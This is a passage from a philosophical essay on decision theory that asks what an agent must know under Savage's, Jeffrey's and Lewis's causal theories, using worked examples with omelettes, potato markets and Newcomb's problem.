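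Of the four kinds of knowledge an agent might need, Simon's objection bears mainly on (d), the full list of possibilities. It doesn't concern (a), because the theory he criticized already allows an alternative to have several possible outcomes. It does concern a weaker form of (c). Simon described each alternative by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, so the agent must know what the alternative *could* yield, but not what it would yield in every state. Whether the objection also concerns (b) depends on what the probabilities are. If they are true chances, a follower of Savage can answer that the agent needs only credences. That is a good answer on (b), but the chess player would still need a credence about each of an enormous number of continuations.

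In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is *substantively* rational when it suits the agent's goals, given the conditions the agent faces. For example, given the prices and nutrients of every food, there is a cheapest adequate diet, and buying it is substantively rational. This standard depends on the agent's goals but not on its beliefs. Behaviour is *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

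Substantive rationality in this sense is fact-relative. Simon said that for a producer who must choose an output before knowing the price, the substantively rational output is the one that suits the actual price. SEU isn't substantive in this sense, because it depends on the producer's credences. It isn't procedural either, since it defines the best option but gives no workable way to find it. Simon grouped it with the substantive theories because, like them, it makes no allowance for the difficulty of computation.

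None of (a) to (d) includes this difficulty. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns may know the length of every road and still not know which trip is shortest. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, and a computer checking a billion per second would take nearly two years to get through them. Other methods are much faster, but the salesman would have to know one, and learning more about the roads wouldn't give him one.

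A defender of SEU can say, as with Feldman's objection about usability, that a standard for choices does not have to be a recipe for making them. Simon's own work also shows that the theory can be useful in practice. He and his colleagues worked out how much a factory should produce each month by assuming that its costs were quadratic, which made the problem easy to solve. They expected the best decision in the model to be a good decision in the factory, even though they didn't believe the real costs were quadratic. This approach is much like Savage's advice to work with small worlds, although Simon classed it as satisficing.

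Simon also cited experiments, but their evidence is less clear than he suggested. In one type of experiment, people predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and the rest are O, and earn a reward for each correct prediction. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but most people look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. This shows that they are wrong about the sequence, but not that they fail to maximize expected utility, because someone who believes there is a pattern should guess whatever the pattern predicts. The other experiments Simon described, in which people gave new evidence too much or too little weight, are also about how people form credences.

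Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes Simon's general point from 1983 that reasoning can begin only from given values and facts about the world, and that any attempt to prove these by logic relies on other unproved values and facts. SEU openly takes its utilities and credences as given, so this is no objection to the definition. But an economist who wants to predict people's behavior needs to know their credences.

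### Expectations that match the true chances

In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), Simon's former colleague John Muth proposed a way to fill the gap. He suggested that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. More exactly, given the same information, their subjective probabilities tend to cluster around the objective ones. He called such expectations "rational", but said he was describing firms, not telling them what they ought to do.

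In a simplified version of Muth's market, 3,000 farmers grow potatoes and must plant before they know the price. Growing q tonnes costs a farmer q²/2 dollars. A farmer who expects a price of p dollars per tonne, and cares only about average profit, maximizes pq − q²/2 by planting p tonnes. Buyers will take 80 − 5p thousand tonnes at price p. Depending on the weather abroad, foreign trade adds 5 thousand tonnes to the supply or removes 5 thousand, with equal probability.

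| Price every farm expects | Total planted (thousand tonnes) | Average price that results |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 45 | $7 |
| $7 | 21 | $11.80 |
| $11.80 | 35.4 | $8.92 |
| $10 | 30 | $10 |

When all the farms expect a high price, they plant a lot and the price ends up low. Farms that always expected the last average price to continue would move down the first three rows. The older "cobweb" theory explained cycles in farm prices this way. Only a forecast of $10 is correct on average when every farm makes it. Under rational expectations, the farms expect $10 and know that foreign trade will make the actual price either $9 or $11.

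SEU does not require any of this. In the first row, each farm expects a profit of 15 × 15 − 112.50 = $112.50, and expects less from planting any other amount. The farms actually lose $7.50 each on average. They have still maximized expected utility by their own credences, because the SEU formula does not tie those credences to the demand for potatoes. In QuantEcon's lecture notes, rational expectations accordingly has two components. The firm must optimize given its belief about the industry's output, and that belief must be correct.

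Muth's hypothesis doesn't entail that any particular farm is right, either. If half the farms expect $15 and half expect $5, together they plant 30 thousand tonnes and the price averages $10. The average forecast is correct, but the farms earn an average of $37.50 each when each could have earned $50. Muth allowed for this, since he thought individual errors matter little to the market unless firms tend to make the same ones.

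Muth's main theoretical argument was that if economists could predict prices much better than firms do, they could get rich by speculating in the goods, running a firm or selling their forecasts. He also had some evidence from studies of real forecasts, which found that expected and actual changes usually went in the same direction, though the expected changes were too small. This fits rational expectations well but is hard to reconcile with the cobweb theory, in which firms that expect an unusually high price normally get an unusually low one, as in the table. Muth cautioned that the comparisons were a little unreliable, because real markets have complications that would make the two theories look more alike. The evidence also concerns averages, and the studies found large differences of opinion between firms.

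Simon thought the proposal ingenious and important, but he denied that unbiased forecasts would reveal much about human rationality, because many rules, both rational and irrational, can include them. For example, a farm that correctly expected $10 but planted 20 tonnes out of habit would only break even.

### Whether competition removes wrong beliefs

Competition might make beliefs true even if individual rationality doesn't. Armen Alchian gave the best-known version of this argument in 1950. In his example, travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one of the roads has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the travellers had a reason for their choice. Similarly, firms that happen to do what is profitable survive, whatever they were thinking. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that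 economists may treat firms *as if* they maximized their expected returns, since firms that fall far short of this tend to go out of business. In his Nobel lecture, Simon listed Friedman among the eminent economists who wanted to keep the study of how people actually decide separate from economics.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that true beliefs are part of rationality. The surviving travellers were lucky, and someone who had carefully chosen another road on excellent but misleading evidence would have run out of petrol. The argument also leaves out the cost of forecasting accurately. In *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, DeCanio (1979) objects to Muth's assumption that good forecasting would help firms survive, because whether it does depends on how costly and difficult it is to forecast well. In the potato market, a farm that expects a price of $15 when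 the average is $10 loses $12.50 by its error, so it would be worse off paying $20 for an accurate forecast.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examined when markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. Their positive result applies to complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. In these markets, a trader's long-run survival depends only on how accurate their beliefs are and how patient they are, not on their attitude to risk.

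To see why accuracy matters, suppose rain has a chance of 1/2 each year. Anna's credence in rain is 0.5 and Ben's is always 0.7. They start out equal, are equally patient and have logarithmic utility. Because Ben thinks rain is likelier than Anna does, he trades away consumption in dry years for more in wet ones. Each wet year multiplies his consumption relative to hers by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each dry year multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so one wet year and one dry year together multiply it by 0.84. After a century with 50 wet years, she consumes about 6,100 times as much as he does, although both have maximized expected utility by their own credences every year.

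Patience can make up for Ben's error. If traders' beliefs stay fixed, as here, we can compare them by the number

ln δ − D

where δ is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to next year's utility relative to this year's, and D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly the trader's probabilities predict events that follow the true ones. A trader with a lower number than someone else eventually vanishes from the market. Anna's D is 0 and Ben's is about 0.087. If Anna's discount factor is 0.85 and Ben's is 0.95, her number is about −0.163 and his is −0.139, so it is Anna who vanishes.

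Ben is easy to beat because he never learns. Blume and Easley found that, other things equal, markets favour people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs did not rule out the truth. Among these people, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better because they lose less while learning. In later work, Blume and Easley showed that the survival conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a trader to stay in the market.

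With incomplete markets, the result can fail. Anna profits from Ben's mistake only because she can bet against him. Suppose they can't trade, and each can save only by investing in a crop that earns 44% in a good year and 0% in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 1/2, but Ben's credence in one is 0.7. Both have a discount factor of 0.85 and get utility √c from consuming c. Anna's best plan is then to save about 87% of her wealth each year, while Ben, who overestimates the return, saves about 94%. They earn the same return on whatever they save, so Ben's wealth grows by about 7% relative to Anna's every year, good or bad. After 50 years he has about 36 times as much as she does.

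This depends on their tastes. If both had logarithmic utility, they would save the same fraction, and Ben's optimism would make no difference. If their utility were −1/c, a high expected return would make them save less, because they would already feel richer. Ben would save 82% and Anna 85%, so Ben would gradually fall behind. Blume and Easley found this kind of dependence in incomplete markets, where tastes as well as beliefs can affect who survives.

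## What Savage's theory requires the agent to know

Anna and Ben disagree about how likely rain is, but each knows what every claim they trade would pay in a wet year and in a dry one. Savage's theory likewise assumes that the agent knows what every act would yield in each state, which is meaning (c). His representation theorem derives credences and utilities from any preferences between acts that obey his seven axioms. The proof needs far more preferences than a cook would ever use, and most of the trouble over meaning (c) comes from the extra ones.

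### The axioms and the theorem

An agent prefers one act to another if, roughly, the agent would choose the first when only those two were available. An act is a function, so any way of assigning consequences to states counts as an act. The omelette example has six consequences and two states, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 acts. The cook can perform only three of them, but in the theory's usual form must rank all 36. By the first axiom, the ranking covers every pair of acts and never runs in a circle. Savage considered allowing some pairs to be incomparable, to accommodate people who feel undecided, but he guessed that this would prove a blind alley.

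Savage's best-known axiom is a formal version of the *sure-thing principle*. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next presidential election, and he would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. In the formal version, the choice between two acts does not depend on the states in which both have the same consequence. If two plans both end in a five-egg omelette when the egg is rotten, replacing that omelette with toast in both plans should not change which plan the cook prefers.

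Another axiom requires the agent's tastes to be independent of states. An agent who prefers one consequence to another must still prefer it after learning that some event (a set of states) has happened, unless the agent had regarded the event as virtually impossible. Savage discussed an apparent counterexample in which someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She would rather have the bathing suit, but not if the picnic turns out to be nowhere near water. Savage answered that consequences, in his sense, are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a racket. He thought that preferences among such consequences would stay the same wherever the picnic was.

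The remaining axioms make it possible to derive numbers from preferences. Suppose someone is about to open a brown egg and a white egg, and will win a dollar for naming one that turns out to be good. If they name the brown egg, Savage infers that they think it more likely to be good than the white one. This inference requires that their choice not depend on whether the prize is a dollar or a penny, and that at least one prize be worth winning. Savage made each requirement an axiom. Under a sixth axiom, the agent can divide the states into events so improbable that changing an act's consequence on any one of them would not reverse a given preference.

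An agent who is sure that some coin is fair, and can imagine tossing it as often as necessary, has events of this kind. If a cook would rather bet on the egg being rotten than on five heads in a row, but would rather bet on four heads in a row than on the egg, the cook's credence in "rotten" is between 1/32 and 1/16. Bets on longer series of tosses narrow the range further. Utilities come from gambles. Give "no omelette" a utility of 0 and "six-egg omelette" a utility of 10. A cook who is indifferent between a five-egg omelette for certain and an 80% chance of a six-egg omelette, with no omelette otherwise, gives the five-egg omelette a utility of 8. (The seventh axiom extends the method to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.)

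Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey his axioms, exactly one probability function over the states can be combined with a utility function over the consequences so that ranking the acts by expected utility matches the agent's own ranking. The utility function is also unique, apart from its zero point and unit.

The credences are unique only on the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state, which the axioms don't establish. Suppose one cook has a credence of 0.2 that the egg is rotten. With the utilities used earlier, the bowl has an expected utility of 8, the saucer 8.6 and throwing the egg away 6.4. A second cook has a credence of 0.5, but if the egg is rotten, its smell makes this cook care only a quarter as much about what happens to breakfast. The second cook's expected utilities are 5, 5.375 and 4, each 0.625 times the first cook's. The same ratio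 holds for all 36 functions, so the two cooks have identical preferences and Savage's method gives both a credence of 0.2.

The axiom about tastes doesn't exclude the second cook, because that cook ranks the consequences in the same order whatever the egg is like. *The shape of incomplete preferences* concludes that attributing state-independent utilities to someone is "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", so the credences that Savage's method yields need not be the person's real degrees of belief. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits the economists Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann with working out this difficulty in full.

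### Moving the doubt into the states

*A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) makes explicit that in Savage's theory, the decision maker cannot be uncertain about the consequence once the decision and the state are fixed. The decision maker must therefore have knowledge of kind (c) to have any act to choose.

Savage counted doubts about consequences as part of the state, and this has become the standard reply. According to *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, which cites the philosopher James Joyce, if an agent doesn't fully know the consequences, we have merely divided up the decision problem incorrectly.

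To illustrate the reply, suppose the cook has a credence of 0.4 that the egg is rotten and, whether or not it is, a credence of 0.1 that a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. An omelette that contains a rotten egg but isn't spoiled has a utility of 8. There are now four states, because the egg is either rotten or not, and a rotten egg either would or wouldn't spoil the omelette.

| | Good egg, rotten ones spoil | Good egg, rotten ones don't | Rotten egg, spoils | Rotten egg, doesn't | SEU |
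|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.36 | |
| Break into bowl | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8.88 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8.2 |
| Throw away | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 |

The bowl is the best choice. A cook who was certain that a rotten egg spoils everything would get only 6 for the bowl and should use the saucer. The bowl is best as long as the cook's credence in spoiling is below 0.3125, and above that the saucer is best. So the cook can be quite unsure what breaking the egg into the bowl would do and still have a definite answer about whether to do it.

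This cook might also wonder whether an omelette that tastes fine could make someone ill, and there is no obvious end to such questions. A more general method is to list the possible consequences of each act directly. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, recommends the *canonical state space*, in which each state specifies the consequence of every available act. With three acts and the six original consequences, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 states. In one of them, breaking the egg into the bowl leads to no omelette, while breaking it into the saucer or throwing it away leads to a five-egg omelette. Many of the states are absurd, such as those in which throwing the egg away produces a six-egg omelette, but the cook can give these a credence of zero.

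Each of these states is defined by what every act would yield in it, so an agent cannot be mistaken about what an act would yield in a given state. What (c) requires the agent to know is therefore true by definition. Everything the cook doesn't know about eggs, bowls and food poisoning is treated as uncertainty about which state is the true one. I think this is a good answer to the charge that Savage's agent needs to know how the world works, because the agent can be completely ignorant of cause and effect as long as it has credences about what its acts might do.

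The method assumes that the agent has the right lists of acts and consequences, which falls under (d), the full list of possibilities. (Some later theories do not start from a given set of states.) The method also assumes that there is a fact about what each act would lead to, including the acts the agent does not perform. If there is no fact about how Briggs's untossed coin would have landed, no state on the list is the true one.

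Mathematical ignorance is harder to represent as uncertainty about the state. Savage wrote that his idealized person cannot be uncertain about a mathematical question that has a provable answer. Suppose someone offers the cook a bet that the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. The canonical state space includes states in which this bet wins and states in which it loses, and a cook who can't do the calculation might give the winning states a total credence of 0.1. For Savage, that would be a failure of logic, because only one answer is possible. Simon's travelling salesman is in a similar position, since the road lengths determine which trip is shortest. So Savage's theory does require the agent to know what its acts would lead to whenever this follows from what it already knows, however long the calculation. In his second edition, Savage mentioned that Ian Hacking had since argued for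 allowing uncertainty about mathematics in a formal theory.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Making (c) true by definition has a drawback, which Schipper shows with a small example. Someone can own a firm or not, and ends up with either $100 or nothing. With two actions and two consequences, there are four states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
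| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Own it in state 2 but not in state 3 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Own it in state 3 but not in state 2 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last two rows are like contracts that transfer the firm in some states and not in others. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions from these states to the two consequences, and only the four in the table make sense. Schipper calls the other 12 *incoherent* because each assigns to some state a consequence that the person could not bring about in that state. For example, one function gives $100 in every state, but state 4 is defined as the state in which neither owning the firm nor not owning it leads to $100.

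That function is a *constant act*, one that has the same consequence in every state. On a canonical list, every constant act is incoherent, because for any consequence there is a state in which no available action leads to it. Adding an action that would produce the missing $100 doesn't help, because the longer list will include a state in which that action also fails to produce it.

Someone deciding whether to own the firm only needs to compare the probabilities of states 2 and 3, because owning it has the higher expected utility if state 2 is more probable. But Savage's theorem derives credences and utilities from preferences, and it needs the strange acts to do so. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that Savage recovers the agent's tastes from its ranking of constant acts and its beliefs from its ranking of acts with two possible consequences. The four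 coherent acts reveal very little, since a person with credences of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the four states ranks these acts in the same order as a person with credences of 0.45, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.45.

We could instead remove states 1 and 4, since all the functions on the remaining two states are coherent, but that would treat as impossible two states that the person may well consider likely. Schipper finds no satisfactory solution, because each one limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. He also warns that whether someone seems to violate the theory can depend on which states we choose, as in Ellsberg's well-known problem about betting on an urn of balls in unknown proportions.

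The same problem arises in Savage's own examples. Suppose I plan to fly to a nearby city and the airline may cancel the flight. Gaifman and Liu point out that a constant act would have me arrive by plane, at the scheduled time, even if the flight is cancelled. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu 2015) makes a similar point about the omelette. The consequence "six-egg omelette" means an omelette made from the six eggs in the story, so the constant act would have to turn five good eggs and a rotten one into a good six-egg omelette.

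The picnic example shows why redescribing the consequences is unlikely to help. An agent could own a tennis racket in any state, so we can easily imagine a constant act that gives her one, but how much she wants it depends on where the picnic is. Savage therefore replaced the racket with fuller descriptions, such as a swim with friends, whose value is more stable. But nobody can swim with friends at a picnic with no water. Savage's theory needs consequences that have the same value in every state and that the agent could have in every state, and describing a consequence more fully makes the first condition more plausible but the second less so.

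Replacing each consequence with a sum of money would reconcile the two requirements in some cases, since a cook can receive $10 whatever the egg is like. But Gaifman and Liu object that it is unclear what it means for a sum of money to be equivalent to an omelette the cook is still making. They also think the theory would lose one of its main attractions, its ability to deal directly with consequences other than money or goods.

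Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, objected that the theory allows nonsensical acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise", as Schipper quotes him. Savage replied that he found this fanciful but not nonsensical, and that he was "prepared to live with" such acts until somebody came up with something better.

They also discussed a man whose wife is gravely ill. Money may mean very little to him if she dies, so he might rather win $100 if she recovers than if a fair coin lands heads, even if he doesn't think her chance of recovery is better than even. To measure his credence by his bets, Savage needed a prize that would be worth as much to the man if she died as if she lived, and such a prize might have to include his wife. Savage accepted this, saying he could contemplate the possibility that the lady "dies medically" and is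 nevertheless restored to her husband in good health.

I think Savage was right that people can imagine such acts, since they understand fairy tales and can say which ending they would prefer. But he had also insisted that preferences should be determined, at least in principle, by decisions between acts and not by introspective questions. Nobody can offer the husband this act, so we can only find out how he ranks it by asking him to imagine it.

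*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) offers a more technical defence. It argues that requiring agents to rank hypothetical acts is not restrictive, because we can always add options without changing the agent's preferences among the original ones. That is true, but there are usually many ways to add them. Given the original utilities, a cook who prefers the bowl to the saucer and the saucer to the bin could have any credence below 1/8 in "rotten", and each credence would produce a different ranking of the imaginary acts. The cook's existing preferences don't determine which ranking is right. So if the cook has no view about miraculous omelettes, the theorem doesn't reveal a credence the cook already had, because the cook must first form new preferences.

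In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the agent's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. He finds the analogy convincing in some cases but thinks a different kind of argument is better in others. The post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* goes further and argues that a theory should never make an agent consider events the agent regards as impossible. For this reason, it favors a later version of Jeffrey's theory.

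Gaifman and Liu keep most of Savage's theory but need only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. Suppose these are receiving nothing and receiving $20, with utilities of 0 and 1. Savage's method of deriving credences from bets still works because it needs only two prizes. The utility of a six-egg omelette can be found from the act "a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, nothing if it is rotten", which doesn't require the cook to imagine a good omelette made with a rotten egg. If the cook is indifferent between this act and a 0.3 chance of $20, the act has a utility of 0.3. If the cook's credence that the egg is good is 0.6, the act gives the omelette with probability 0.6, so the omelette's utility in that state is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

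This method gives up some generality. The utility of a consequence may now depend on the states in which it occurs, and the method covers acts with finitely many possible consequences, though Gaifman and Liu extend it to some infinite cases. They think this is enough for any decision a human being is likely to face, and I agree. The greater worry is that the method relies entirely on the two remaining prizes to measure credences. If $20 is worth less to the ill woman's husband when she dies, this method gets his credence wrong just as Savage's does. Gaifman and Liu greatly reduce the number of impossible things an agent must consider, but some remain, because the two constant acts would also be incoherent on Schipper's full list of states.

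### Small worlds and the grand world

The cook's consequences are also less definite than they look. If a bad egg ruins breakfast, the cook might make toast or take the family to a restaurant, and either could have further consequences. Savage treated "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" as a single act, different from "break into bowl, and in case of disaster go out". Taken to its limit, this means that a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live the rest of their life in every possible circumstance. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, because nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

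People therefore have to work with *small worlds*. Savage obtained a small world from the *grand world*, the complete description, by ignoring some of the differences between its states. Suppose the grand world describes whether each of a dozen eggs is good or rotten, and the small world describes only the one brown egg among them. Then the small-world state "the brown egg is rotten" corresponds to 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the grand world, one for each combination of good and rotten eggs among the other 11.

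The consequences become coarser as well. Savage imagined Jones deciding whether to buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. How much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets the long holiday he hopes for, whether anyone in his family falls ill and whether prices rise. So owning the convertible, which we naturally treat as a definite consequence in the small world, is really an act in the grand world, with uncertain consequences of its own. Savage concluded that a true consequence is an idealization that we can perhaps never come close to.

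This seems to relax the demands of (c) considerably, because Jones doesn't have to know what owning the convertible will be like. He can treat "convertible" as a single consequence and give it the average of the utilities it might turn out to have, though this shortcut can lead to the wrong choice.

Suppose Jones thinks that a fine summer and a wet one are equally likely. Compared with having no car, a convertible is worth 30 units to him in a fine summer and 10 in a wet one, which averages 20. He can have one of two free lottery tickets. The weather ticket wins the convertible if the summer is fine. The drum ticket wins it if a number drawn from a drum of 1 to 100 is 60 or lower. If Jones uses the average value for both, the weather ticket is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 and the drum ticket 0.6 × 20 = 12, so he takes the drum ticket. But the weather ticket wins the car only in a fine summer, when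 the car is worth 30, so the ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × 30 = 15. The drum ticket is still worth 12, because the draw is independent of the weather. Jones chose the worse ticket even though his credence in a fine summer and his average value for the car were both right.

If Jones instead considers the full problem and takes the weather ticket, anyone who studies his choices in the small world will misjudge his credence in a fine summer. He would be indifferent between the weather ticket and a drum ticket with a 75% chance of winning, so Savage's method suggests a credence of 0.75, although his actual credence is 0.5.

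Savage found the general formula for this distortion. Let D be the amount by which one small-world consequence is better than another, which may vary with the state of the grand world. The credence that Savage's method derives in the small world for an event B is then

Q(B) = P(B) × E(D given B) / E(D)

where P(B) is the agent's actual credence in B, E(D) is the average of D by the agent's credences, and E(D given B) is its average over the states in B. For Jones and the fine summer, this is 0.5 × 30/20 = 0.75. It is the same arithmetic that made the two cooks indistinguishable, with one of them caring less about breakfast when the egg is rotten.

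A small world can satisfy all seven axioms and still be distorted in this way. Savage called a small world that satisfies the axioms a *pseudo-microcosm*, and a *microcosm* if its credences also agree with those of the grand world. The credences agree if the difference in value between the consequences is on average the same whichever event occurs. A draw from a drum normally meets this condition, because the numbers affect Jones's life only through the lottery. The weather doesn't, at least for someone who wants a convertible, because a convertible is worth more to them in good weather.

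An agent would need to know a good deal about the grand world to check the condition in general, and Savage introduced small worlds to avoid requiring this knowledge. He thought an agent was unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he admitted he had no usable test for one and called this "ground for caution". I think the risk is greater than he suggested, because winnings often matter more in some states than in others. This is why people buy insurance that pays out when their house has burned down.

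A later solution, according to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*, is Joyce's theory, in which an option has the same expected utility however finely or coarsely we divide the states. In Jones's case, the entry for the weather ticket in the "fine summer" column must then be the value of the convertible given a fine summer, 30, and not its overall average of 20. He can leave the column as coarse as it is and still doesn't need to know whether he will get his long holiday or what the car will cost to repair, but he does need some idea of how good it would be to have a convertible if the summer is fine.

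## Jeffrey's theory, and agents unsure of what they are able to do

To value a convertible given a fine summer, Jones has to average over everything that owning one might then involve. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey based his whole decision theory on such averages. His agent needs only credences about what will happen if it performs each act, so it does not have to know what the act would yield in each state. It must still have acts to choose between, and philosophers disagree about how much it has to know about them.

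### Acts, states and consequences as propositions

Savage's acts are functions from states to consequences. Jeffrey replaced acts, states and consequences with propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. "The egg is rotten", "the cook breaks the egg into the bowl" and "there is no omelette" are all propositions, and the cook can have a credence in each and want each to be true. To perform an act is to make a proposition true. Jeffrey's reason for this, quoted by Schwarz (2020) in *Objects of Choice*, is that a human agent is part of nature, so the agent's acts are "ingredients in states of nature".

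The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σₒ P(o | A) · u(o)

where o runs through a list of mutually exclusive consequences and P(o | A) is the agent's credence in o on the assumption that A is true. The function f(s) from Savage's formula has gone.

Savage's method needed four states for the cook who has a credence of 0.4 that the egg is rotten and doubts that one rotten egg would spoil an omelette. Jeffrey's theory needs only the cook's credences about what will result if the egg goes into the bowl: 0.6 for a good six-egg omelette, 0.36 for an edible omelette with a rotten egg in it, and 0.04 for no omelette. With the same utilities as before, putting the egg into the bowl is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.36 × 8 + 0.04 × 0 = 8.88, the same value the four-state table gave. The cook could have formed these credences just by remembering past breakfasts, without any view about which states lead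 to which results.

The utility of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true. If the cook uses the bowl and gets some kind of omelette, the average utility is (0.6 × 10 + 0.36 × 8)/0.96 = 9.25. The cook could therefore list only two consequences, "omelette" and "no omelette", and would get the same expected utility as before, 0.96 × 9.25 = 8.88. Bradley's traveller, who doesn't know whether arriving late would mean losing the appointment, can treat "late" in the same way. It doesn't matter how finely the agent describes the consequences, as long as each description gets the right average.

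Jeffrey's agent also doesn't have to rank a good omelette made with a rotten egg, because the theory concerns only propositions that the agent thinks could be true. To prefer one proposition to another is roughly to prefer learning that it is true. However, preferences now determine credences less precisely. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and under it, many different sets of credences usually fit the same preferences.

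| Proposition | Vera's credence | Vera's utility | Will's credence | Will's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Cloud or sun | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rain or sun | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rain or cloud | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| Rain | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Vera and Will rank all six propositions in the same order, with the same tie in the middle. Yet Vera thinks rain and sun equally likely, while Will thinks sun three times as likely as rain. Will's credence in each proposition is Vera's multiplied by 1 + u/2, where u is Vera's utility for the proposition, and his utility is hers divided by the same factor. Using another multiple of u would give different credences and utilities that fit the same ranking, provided that the factor stays positive for every proposition. This freedom disappears only if utilities have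 neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Savage's theorem yields a single set of credences, at least if we assume that consequences have the same utility in every state. Bolker's theorem may not even determine which of two propositions the agent thinks more likely. Someone trying to infer Vera's credences from her preferences could solve this problem by asking her whether she thinks rain or sun more likely. Vera doesn't have the problem, because she already has credences and can put them into the formula.

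### Good news and good results

P(o | A) measures how strongly the act A indicates the consequence o, which can differ from how strongly A promotes o. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz imagines Jack, who can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine and driver for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, so hiring it would indicate that he is rich. That is no reason to recommend the limousine to him, because hiring it would not make him rich.

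The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested a case in which this kind of reasoning is more tempting. He speculated that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a gene might cause both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Fisher was wrong, but suppose you believe him. Smoking is worth 10 to you and cancer −100, and you think everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. Your credence that you have the gene is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. Jeffrey's formula gives smoking a value of 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining a value of −20, so by that formula you should abstain. But abstaining won't remove the gene. If you have it, smoking gives you −90 instead of −100, and if you don't, it gives you 10 instead of 0.

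*Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists Fisher's gene among the "causal counterexamples" to theories like Jeffrey's, along with Newcomb's problem, after which such cases are usually named. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the $1 million, but can't cause the money to be there.

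Several philosophers responded with a *causal decision theory*. In it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the probabilities of the outcomes still depend on the option, but the dependence has to be causal and not merely evidential. David Lewis published the best-known version in 1981, and *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 2012) reprints it. Lewis praised the usual theory as simple and elegant, but observed that it leaves causal relations out altogether. His own formula is

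U(A) = Σₖ P(K) · V(A & K)

Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. V(A & K) is the value of act A if K is true. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* stresses that these hypotheses are causally independent of the choice. That is why Lewis weighted them by P(K), the agent's credence in K before it assumes anything about what it will do.

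In the smoking case there are two hypotheses: you have the gene and will get cancer whatever you do, or you lack it and won't. If your credence in the gene is 0.5, smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50. Smoking is worth 10 units more than abstaining whatever that credence is.

Defenders of Jeffrey's formula often answer that smokers who feel the craving already have the bad news about their genes. Once they take the craving into account, lighting a cigarette gives them no further evidence, and the two formulas agree. This may well be right about smoking, but the answer is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, where you don't know what the predictor looked for in you. Some philosophers accept that one should take only one box.

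Lewis's formula reintroduces causation without requiring the agent to know what causes what. Suppose you give a credence of 0.05 to a third hypothesis, on which you lack the gene but smoking would give you cancer. The risk of causing cancer then lowers the expected utility of smoking by 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the 10 that smoking is worth to you. If your credence in the hypothesis rises above 0.1, you should give up smoking.

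Dependency hypotheses are much like Schipper's canonical states, which specify what every available act would lead to. Lewis also allowed a hypothesis to specify only the chances of the results. For Briggs's coin, which nobody tosses, a hypothesis can assign a 50% chance of heads even if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. So on either version, an agent can be very ignorant about what its acts would lead to, but it needs credences about this.

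### When the description gives away too much

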